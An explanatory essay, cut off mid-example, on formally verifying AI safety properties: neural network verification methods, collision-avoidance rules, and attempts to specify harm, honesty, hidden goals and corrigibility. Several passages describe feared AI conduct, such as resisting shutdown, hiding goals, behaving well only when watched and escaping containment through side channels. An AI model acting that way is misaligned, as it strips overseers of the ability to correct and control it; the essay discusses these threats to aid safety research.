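# Formal verification of AI safety properties as a milestone toward safe advanced AI

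## What does it mean to prove an AI system safe, and why call that a milestone?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a way a computer can check, that a system has a stated property in every case the property covers. For decades, engineers have used it on software and hardware where a single error can undermine everything built on top, such as compilers and the cores of operating systems. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks. Some people who worry about very capable AI hope it could one day prove, as testing cannot, that an AI system will never do certain dangerous things, even in situations nobody thought to try.

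They are mostly worried about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In the first essay of a series on the subject, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the behaviour that would lead there. An AI might resist shutdown, misrepresent its motives or abilities, escape from the computers meant to hold it, or gather resources without permission. Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" if it does such things when neither its user nor its designer intended it to. Control is lost when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think it implausible, while others think even human extinction is a plausible result.

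*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025), the third essay in the series, lists some "new ability to formally verify the safety properties of our AI systems" as a possible waystation, but doesn't elaborate. Waystations are milestones that fall short of the end state but can still serve as goals for planning. Other examples are a worldwide pause on the most advanced AI development and safe AI systems that do research on AI safety. Carlsmith considers two end states that avoid loss of control. "Victory" also secures the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is AI vastly better than people at almost every kind of thinking, while "costly non-failure" gives up some of those benefits. A footnote adds that one might see "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals for quantitative safety guarantees, as aiming at waystations like formal verification.

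Carlsmith lists the milestone in the essay without discussing it further or arguing for it, but he does offer a standard to judge it by. He writes that a good waystation makes it clear "why the path becomes much easier from there". He also warns that people who concentrate too hard on making AI "provably safe" may neglect humbler methods that would have worked. The milestone he lists is an ability, so one proof about one system would hardly qualify, because developers replace their systems every few months and would need to prove each new one safe.

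### One line of code

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a paper about checking everyday software, defines formal program verification as proving a formal property against a formal model of a program running in some environment. This requires a mathematical description of the system, called the model, and a precise statement of the property, called the specification. It also involves a proof and a checker that goes through the proof's steps. A single line of ordinary code is enough to show how these parts fit together and how they can fail to.

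Binary search is the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. To find the middle it needs the position halfway between two others:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Suppose a line of code adds two whole numbers, low and high, halves the sum, and drops any fraction. Testing it on 2 and 7 gives 4, which shows that it works for that pair. A specification can require much more, such as that the result lies between low and high, inclusive, for all whole numbers where low is no greater than high. To prove this, note that the sum is at least twice low and at most twice high, so half of it is at least low and at most high. Because low is a whole number, dropping a fraction cannot take the result below it. This proof covers infinitely many pairs, which no amount of testing could do.

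Longer programs contain loops, which are usually verified by induction. One shows that a property holds before the first pass through the loop and that each pass preserves it. The property then holds after any number of passes.

The line of code has a bug even though the proof about the midpoint is correct. Bloch (2006) recounts in *Extra, Extra* that Jon Bentley proved a binary search with this calculation correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and then tested it, yet the error went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

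But the computer stores these numbers in 32 bits, so none can exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,400,000,000, their sum is too large, wraps around to a negative number, and gives a "midpoint" of −847,483,648. Such a pair is a counterexample, a concrete input for which the specification fails. The proof's reasoning was valid, but it modeled the machine incorrectly by assuming the whole numbers of school arithmetic, which have no upper limit. With an accurate model, software can find the fault on its own. Levent Erkok's SBV, a theorem-proving library for Haskell, flags the overflow when given the 32-bit version.

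Testing every case was also impractical. The line might have to process about 2.3 billion billion pairs of positions, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need some 73 years. Roughly half of the pairs cause an overflow, but nobody ran into them because they arise only in lists of around a billion entries, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book.

One of Bloch's repairs is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`. If low is not negative and high is at least as large as low, neither the difference nor the final result can exceed high, so nothing overflows. Under these assumptions, the proof holds for the real 32-bit machine. Bloch concluded that programmers need both proofs and tests, and that even together they won't eliminate bugs.

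### What a proof asks people to trust

For anything much bigger than a midpoint calculation, people use a verifier, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a complete verifier as one that never rejects a system that has the property. A verifier that must answer yes or no is always right if it is both sound and complete. Many practical tools are sound but sometimes give up without reaching a verdict.

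Finding a proof is often far harder than checking one. It takes some searching to discover that 4,294,967,297 is not prime, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying 641 by 6,700,417. The two factors are a certificate, a mathematical object that establishes a property and is easier to check than to find. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq rely on the same difference. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small core program checks every step in the same way, regardless of who wrote it or how clever the argument is. This matters more now that proofs are easy to generate. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that generative AI has changed how much effort it takes to produce candidate proofs but has not, by itself, changed how much it takes to trust them.

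A proof is reliable only if every part of its trusted base is correct, which includes the specification, the model of the system, the assumptions and the checker. Bentley's proof failed because its model was wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, credits formal verification with "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and the assumptions deserve as much attention as the guarantee.

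Quinn Dougherty's essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes two ways a computer can fail its owner. The program may depart from its specification, or it may follow a specification that poorly describes what people needed. A proof rules out the first failure but does nothing about the second. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) therefore recommends that a human check the specification and leave the verifier to check whether the program meets it.

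### Why a trained network can be the subject of a theorem

These ideas can also be applied to a neural network, although nobody writes down how it should behave. Instead, an automatic training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. Once training stops, the weights are fixed numbers in a file, and the computer processes an input with plain arithmetic. It multiplies the input by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. The most popular such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. As Albarghouthi (2021) puts it in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, "Neural networks are programs". They are simpler than most programs in one way, because the size of the input determines in advance how many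 steps a run will take.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses two tiny networks as examples, each with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units. The weights of the first were chosen by hand. Its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third is always x₂, so the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁ if x₁ is the larger input, and x₂ otherwise. Checking these two cases proves that the network computes the maximum of its inputs for every pair of real numbers.

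The second network has the same wiring, but its weights are untidy numbers such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, much like those that training produces, so it is harder to see what it computes. It gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. From these results, one might guess that the network roughly takes the maximum and that its output is never below either input. The second part of that guess is false, because the inputs 4 and 93 give 92.79.

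A narrower statement about the same network has a proof. It covers only inputs where 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 10.

1. The third unit computes max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂). Since x₁ is no larger than x₂, this is always zero.
2. The other two units compute 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ and −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂. Neither sum can be negative here, so ReLU leaves both alone.
3. With the output weights filled in, the whole network shrinks to −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07.
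4. This differs from x₂ by 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂, which always lies between −0.006 and 0.07.

So for each of the infinitely many pairs in that range, the output is within 0.07 of the larger input. The bound can fail when the conditions aren't met. For example, given 10 and 0, which violate the second condition, the network outputs 10.85.

The argument just follows the arithmetic, so it doesn't require anyone to know why the weights have the values they have. Alan Turing worked in much the same way in 1949, when he proved a small program correct by establishing one fact for each instruction and combining them, and Albarghouthi notes that proofs about neural networks still go like this. Bollig also gives the general result that, for networks built from ReLU units, an algorithm can in principle settle every question that can be phrased with linear arithmetic and ordinary logic. This is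 much harder in practice, since a real network may have billions of weights and this one has a dozen or so.

### Three claims that share a name

Carlsmith's line doesn't specify what someone would verify, and people use "verified AI" for at least three different things. Suppose a laboratory machine makes DNA to order and uses a neural network to screen the orders. One could try to prove that the network flags every sequence that differs from a known pathogen in only a few places, that the machine never starts work on an order the network has flagged, or that nothing the machine makes will ever hurt anybody. These claims need different evidence, and proving one does not prove the others.

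The first is a claim about the network itself, like the theorem about Bollig's second example. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives a serious example: a family of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from hitting other aircraft. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far too big for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that computers round their numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact, which repeats Bentley's mistake, may not apply to the machine that runs the network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems, the most capable of their time, will behave.

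The second claim concerns the software and hardware around the network. The same document suggests proving properties of three things: code that AI systems write, the scaffolding that connects a model to its tools, and the measures that contain it. Such a proof can treat the model as a black box and hold whatever the model outputs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security field, values this approach because it removes entire classes of vulnerability instead of one flaw at a time, though it grants that some risk will remain. Dougherty has given up on proofs about large networks and favours this work, but concedes that a superintelligent system could probably still escape a verified container through side channels, which are physical effects that the proof leaves out. These proofs also don't cover the network's own mistakes, so even a perfect lock on the DNA machine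 would not stop a dangerous order that the network had wrongly approved.

The third claim, about effects on the world, is closest to what people usually mean by "safe". Carlsmith's footnote also concerns this claim, since guaranteed safe AI relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. For DNA machines, he says, proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* defends the DNA proposal as narrower than its critics suppose, and quotes a passage about machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Both can be right, since it is reasonable to try to prove that a machine refuses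 everything on a list, but someone must still decide what belongs on the list.

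## Which safety properties can be stated precisely enough to prove?

A verifier needs a specification to check against, and some safety properties are much easier to specify than others. The easy ones are limits on which numbers a network may output for certain numerical inputs. Properties that involve words such as "harm" and "honest" are hard to specify because those words have no agreed mathematical definition. Most of the properties that bear on loss of control are of this second kind.

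### Small changes to an input

Local robustness is about the easiest property to state. Take an input x₀, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if:

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x₀)

The bars stand for a measure of distance, which varies between papers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the largest change to any single number in the input, so every pixel may shift by up to ε at once. Bollig adds up the changes instead, which allows one big change or many tiny ones. Someone also has to choose ε. When Katz and colleagues tested five inputs on a small network for aircraft, three passed at every distance up to 0.1. For another, they found a counterexample at 0.05 and a proof at 0.025.

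A proof of local robustness shows that no imperceptible change to a particular image will make a network misclassify it. It doesn't show that the network classified the original correctly, since a network that calls every picture a cat is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only images close to the original. Ideally it would cover every realistic input, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that usually nobody can define that set precisely. The common compromise is to use a small region around each training example. Requiring robustness everywhere wouldn't work, because wherever the answer switches from one class to another, nearly identical inputs lie on both sides.

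A misread stop sign can kill someone, but it won't put an AI beyond human correction. Robustness matters more for loss of control when a classifier screens another AI's actions, because small changes to a dangerous action might get it past the classifier. Malware detectors already face this problem, since attackers try to fool them by, for example, adding harmless bytes to a file. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for detectors facing such attacks.

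### Rules for avoiding a collision

Local robustness is a special case of a more general kind of rule, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as:

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

P says which inputs the rule covers, f(x) is the network's output, and Q says what that output must be like.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified flight computers have little memory. An array of 45 neural networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong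 right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use.

The engineers behind the collision-avoidance software also formulated rules for it. One says that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As a formula, this becomes:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

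Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ and ψ are the intruder's direction and heading in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved the rule for 42 networks. They left out three that apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least a minute.

In the situation this theorem covers, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second, which is too little to help much by then. The proof shows that the network doesn't do something absurd in this situation, but proving that aircraft following the advice stay apart would also take a model of how they move.

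Some of the other rules fared differently:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | Proved for 41 networks, no verdict in time for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No verdict in time for the one network tested |
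| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

The two false rules failed for different reasons. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, so the second rule in the table was too strict. The counterexample to the last rule was an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and this was fixed by retraining the network. A counterexample shows only that a network violates a rule, and a person still has to decide which of the two to fix.

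### Comparing two inputs

Some properties compare what a network does with two different inputs. Bollig's example of fairness is a network that decides on loans:

for all x and x′ that agree on every feature except the sensitive ones, decision(x) = decision(x′)

This rules out, for example, a refusal that depends directly on gender, but it doesn't stop the network from using a postcode that reveals an applicant's ethnicity. Tumlin and colleagues can certify this kind of fairness over continuous ranges of inputs, and their tool reports the proportion of those ranges for which it found a proof.

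Monotonicity, a similar property, requires that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ are equal except that feature i is larger in x′. A bank might want this for income, so that a raise never lowers anyone's credit score. Violations of either property can be unjust, but they leave people in charge of the system.

The same kind of formula could express a property closer to loss of control. It would require the AI to take the same action in two situations, x and x′, that differ only in whether it can tell that people are watching. This would rule out an AI that behaves well only under observation. But the difference between x and x′ is harder to specify here than in the loan example, where gender is a single box on a form, because almost anything in a long text might reveal a test, including an odd phrase or a date.

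### Limits on actions

For an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps, a simple specification is a list of what it may do:

for every history h, action(h) ∈ Allowed(h)

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a way to guarantee a rule about a system's inputs and outputs without analysing the network inside it. They assume a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If the judge returns false for the network's output, the system substitutes a default output for which the judge returns true. Every output of the system therefore passes the judge, provided the network always finishes its computation.

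Violations could be serious, because an agent would have to take actions to escape or to disable an off switch. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. It's easy to forbid a particular command but much harder to forbid "gathering resources without permission", which an agent could do through a series of commands that each look ordinary. A filter that blocks everything would also satisfy the formula, so a sensible specification must require some useful work too.

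### Bounds on harm

Some risks won't go to zero, so one might settle for a ceiling:

P(harm within T steps) ≤ p

The time period T matters as much as the probability limit p. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a billion actions will cause about a thousand harms. Since losing control even once could be permanent, a useful limit would have to cover the entire time a system runs.

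A probabilistic guarantee also needs a source for its probabilities. For networks too large for an exact proof, Tumlin and colleagues offer a mode that runs the network on samples and derives a statistical guarantee. This offers little assurance against an adversary who deliberately picks unusual inputs. For an AI that acts in the open world, the probabilities would have to come from a world model.

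The formula also contains the word "harm". Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define it using a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how some facts determine others. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and there is a default utility, roughly what the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if both of these hold:

1. The outcome's utility is below the default.
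2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Strict harm" also requires the outcome to be no better than what would actually have happened under the alternative. The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping golf clubs that Robin would have liked but had no reason to expect, but he does harm a waiter in the United States by withholding a tip, because waiters there expect one.

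Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the fence has a utility of 0.5, hitting the stationary car 0, and avoiding injury 1, which is also the default. The test for causation allows some actual facts to be held fixed. If the car doesn't swerve, but the fact that it never hit the other car is held fixed, Bob is uninjured, so the swerve harmed him. It didn't strictly harm him, because with nothing held fixed, his car would have hit the stationary car. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the swerve strictly harmed him.

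Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle this dispute, and they give no general method for choosing the default. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), compare what happened with a default action instead. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this approach, a doctor who follows the guidelines causes no harm even if the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues in turn criticise Beckers and colleagues' definition for leaving too much freedom to choose hypothetical circumstances that produce harm.

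Both definitions make disagreements clearer, which is useful in a court or an accident investigation. But to prove an AI harmless, someone would first have to settle the utilities, the defaults and the available options for everyone it might affect. Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to be manageable because their causal models will be small, but a model of everything a powerful AI might do to society would be large.

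### Honesty and hidden goals

Honesty is very important for preventing loss of control, because people who can't trust an AI's reports may not notice what else it does wrong. A specification such as "whenever the AI asserts m, it believes m" would need a formula for what a network believes, and nobody has one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines honesty by whether the AI's messages are true rather than by whether the AI believes them. The AI speaks a small logical language in which each message corresponds to the set of situations where it is true. The AI scores +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise. This rules out false statements, but it treats an honest mistake as a lie, and an AI that says nothing, or says only things that are true but misleading, still scores +1. For today's language models, which use ordinary English, Nayebi proposes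 tests of factual accuracy, but these can't prove anything about untested cases.

There is no standard formula for the absence of hidden goals either. Melo and colleagues describe the worry that training could produce a model with an objective of its own. It would do what its designers want during training and pursue something else once in use. One can avoid defining "goal" by using their judge J and requiring that, for every input i to a model M:

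J(i, M(i)) = true

A proof that a model's output is acceptable for every possible input would rule out unacceptable behavior caused by a hidden goal. But the test for acceptable output would have to be correct even in situations nobody has imagined. A proof restricted to inputs like those in training would miss the case people worry about, in which a model behaves well on those inputs and pursues a hidden goal on others.

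### Accepting correction

A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi starts from five conditions that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing its shutdown button, doesn't try to get the button pressed, makes sure that any agents it creates also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its job. Violating the first two is close to what losing control means, so a proof that an agent meets them would be valuable.

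An earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), adds a safety layer to an agent and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In hostile universes, outside forces may be strong enough to break it.

Nayebi proves that an agent maximising a single total reward cannot meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain class. If staying on earns more reward than shutting down, for instance, the best policy is to stay on. Nayebi instead proposes scoring the agent separately on five things: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. In a one-round game, the agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to say yes or no. Waiting scores +1 and the other two moves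 score −1, so Nayebi can prove that the best policy always waits.

This shows that corrigibility can be defined precisely, at least in a simple game. The result that matters is the one for longer games, but it covers only very short-sighted agents, and the agents people fear plan far ahead. Its discount factor γ means that a reward one round from now counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Nayebi requires a safety margin that is no larger than the fourth weight but larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes the first four weights. The fourth weight is the smallest of these, so the sum is more than four times as large as that weight. This means 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which is possible only if γ is below one ninth.

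The theorem's limit on the chance of failure also multiplies any error in learning or planning by a factor that, for such a small γ, exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. This error is the largest over all possible histories, whereas ordinary testing measures an average over some of them. Nayebi describes what remains as the standard machine-learning problem of learning the five scores accurately, but showing that a network's error is tiny on every history is a hard verification problem.

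Even perfect corrigibility wouldn't be enough for safety in the broader sense. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the one-round conditions and still do more harm than good. Showing that people benefit requires assuming a vigilant human who presses the button whenever acting has a worse expected result than stopping.

### From intentions to formulas

These cases all illustrate the specification problem, which is that people often know what they want but can't state it mathematically. Even for an everyday task like detecting pedestrians, nobody can define in terms of pixels exactly which images contain one. Bollig remarks that if people could write down such definitions, they probably wouldn't need a neural network. Developers instead use labelled examples, which cover only finitely many inputs, whereas a specification has to cover all the relevant ones.

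One way around this is to specify the whole system. For a car with automatic emergency braking, one can require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object, then work out how accurate the neural network processing its camera images must be for that to hold. This works because distance is easy to define, whereas there is no obvious way to measure whether a system keeps humans in control.

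A specification can also be precise but wrong. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The specification must also require the output to contain the same entries as the input.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what users informally ask for and what a program does the "intent gap", and considers it the key challenge now that AI systems write so much code. Remedies range from a few tests that clear up likely misunderstandings to complete specifications for formal verification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) measures whether AI agents can write complete specifications. An agent receives a programming-contest problem in ordinary language and must state formally which inputs are allowed and which outputs are correct. The benchmark then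 turns these statements into runnable checks and tests them on concrete cases.

Having an AI write the specification works for contest problems because people already know the right answers to the test cases. AI may well make ordinary software specifications easier to write this way. But people have no comparable set of known answers for deception or hidden goals, and it would be odd to rely on an AI's own definition of honesty to check whether that AI is honest.

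### The objection from undecidability

Some people argue that proving an AI safe is impossible in principle, usually on the basis of Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property. Formally, let φₓ be the function that program number x computes, and let P be a set of such functions that contains some but not all of them. Then the set {x : φₓ ∈ P} is undecidable.

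The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This is known as the halting problem. Nayebi applies it to agents by imagining one that runs a given program and does something catastrophic if the program ever stops. That agent is safe exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that could tell, for every agent, whether it is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

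Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. For instance, an agent that prints "hello" and then stops is obviously safe. The theorem also allows sound verifiers that sometimes return "don't know", and complete methods for restricted classes, such as the ReLU networks that Bollig discusses. It applies equally to ordinary software, which engineers have verified for decades.

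Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems so that questions about their alignment are decidable. An ordinary feed-forward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge. This is infeasible in practice, since even a 100-byte message has 2^800 possible values. Agents call a model repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues would force them to stop by using a step counter or a penalty that grows until continuing is never worthwhile. They also suggest assembling systems from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties. They acknowledge that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned.

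Nayebi also limits the number of steps and claims that a fast randomised procedure can then decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero. Taken literally, this claim seems too strong. An agent could guess the solution to a hard puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. Deciding whether it can ever misbehave would then require knowing whether the puzzle has a solution, which a sample of runs would almost never reveal.

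In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that one can verify a fixed system at a given moment, but argues that a truly general AI would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. The paper concludes that only a system that no longer changes what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor would need a certificate too.

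Rice's theorem applies here too, with the same limit. If the system may install a new version only with a proof that the version is safe, nobody has to predict the result of every possible change. Some harmless improvements would have to wait, perhaps forever, because nobody could find a proof, and developers would face a delay before each upgrade. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as giving up generality.

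## How does a program prove something about a neural network?

Most verifiers for neural networks do two things. They compute limits on what a network can output, and if those limits are too loose to settle the question, they divide the problem into cases and try again. Both steps can be followed by hand on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1. Its building block is again the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network has two ReLU units and adds their outputs:

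h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 2.5. Trying a few inputs makes this plausible, since (1, 0) and (1, 1) both give 2, and (0, 1) gives 1. A verifier has to prove it for every pair of inputs.

### Interval bounds

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces every number in the network with a range. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ has the same range as h₁. Adding the two ranges shows that y lies between 0 and 4.

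This is true, but it doesn't prove the specification. The range is too wide because separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ leave out the fact that h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, while h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. In a deep network the excess tends to build up, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. But the whole method takes only slightly more computation than running the network twice, so verifiers often begin with it.

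### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps formulas in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible and puts in numbers only at the end. The obstacle is the bend in the ReLU function, which no single linear formula can describe. One can, however, draw a straight line above it. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over that range. In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is (z + 2)/2. Using it for both units gives

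y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, which couldn't happen with ranges. The new limit of 3 is still above 2.5, so the specification remains unproved. If the specification had allowed outputs up to 3.5, the proof would be finished.

CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a version that first runs interval propagation to find the "stable" units, whose inputs can't change sign. A stable unit is always on (its output equals its input) or always off (its output is zero), so a straight line describes it exactly, and only unstable units need approximating. CROWN then works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit with a line, and each unit's input with its formula in terms of the previous layer, until only the network's inputs are left.

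If a unit's output is subtracted later in the network, an upper limit on the total requires a lower limit on that output. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU graph, but the choice of α can greatly affect the limit. Using the same α for both units in the example gives y ≥ 2αx₁, which can be as low as −2α. The lower limit on y is therefore −2 when α = 1 and 0, the true minimum, when α = 0. A refinement called α-CROWN tunes these slopes with the same kind of gradual adjustment used to train networks. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid limit, so a poor choice only makes the result less precise.

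In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the backward calculation for the intermediate layers. This gives tighter ranges, which make more units stable and bring the lines closer to the graph for the rest. A faster variant skips this step but gives looser limits.

Better slopes can't fix this example, though. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the lines allow both h₁ and h₂ to be 1.5, although the real network gives 1 for each. As long as each unit is limited separately, a total of 3 is possible. A limit that involves several units at once can exclude such combinations, but computing these limits for a whole network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a few units that seem to contribute most to the problem. They added this method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on networks that read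 handwritten digits. It solved 49% more problems than Marabou without the addition and cut the running time by 17%.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the approximation one unit at a time. It picks an unstable unit, considers separately the inputs that turn it on and those that turn it off, and computes new limits for each case. In the example:

1. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and y = h₂, which interval propagation has already limited to 2. This case is finished.
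2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. Using the upper line for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3, so this case needs another split.
3. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
4. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The second split leaves three cases, which together cover all the inputs. In each case y is at most 2, so the specification holds. The limit is exact, because every input with x₁ = 1 gives an output of 2.

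Two units can be on or off in four combinations, but the proof needed only three cases because the limits settled both combinations with h₁ off in one step. On larger networks, whether a proof is feasible depends on such reductions, so researchers put much effort into choosing which unit to split and how to discard cases early. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the region that remains to be searched, which reduced the number of cases by 96% on some problems.

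A finished case can also come with a certificate. In case 4, a counterexample would need y = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 and y > 2.5. Doubling the second condition and combining it with the first gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The certificate is the list of multipliers that produces the contradiction. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes combining the certificates for all the cases into a single proof, but gives only a plan for testing the idea.

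### Exact encodings

One can also give the entire problem to a solver that handles either-or choices exactly. The solver looks for a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the specification is proved. For an integer-programming solver, each unit gets a switch δ that must be either 0 or 1. With inputs between −2 and 2, the constraints for a unit are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2δ, h ≤ z + 2(1 − δ)

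When δ is 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and when δ is 0, they force h to be 0. If the switch δ could also take values between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints would give 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the upper line from before. So dropping the requirement that each switch be fully on or off in the exact problem gives the linear bound.

*Reluplex*, which Katz and colleagues used for the aircraft networks, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some of the network's equations be wrong for a while and repairs them one by one. Suppose someone asks for an input to the small network that makes y at least 1.5. A search might go like this:

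1. Start with every value at 0. Since y is too small, raise it to 1.5, which requires h₁ = 1.5.
2. The input to that unit is still 0, so raise it to 1.5 as well.
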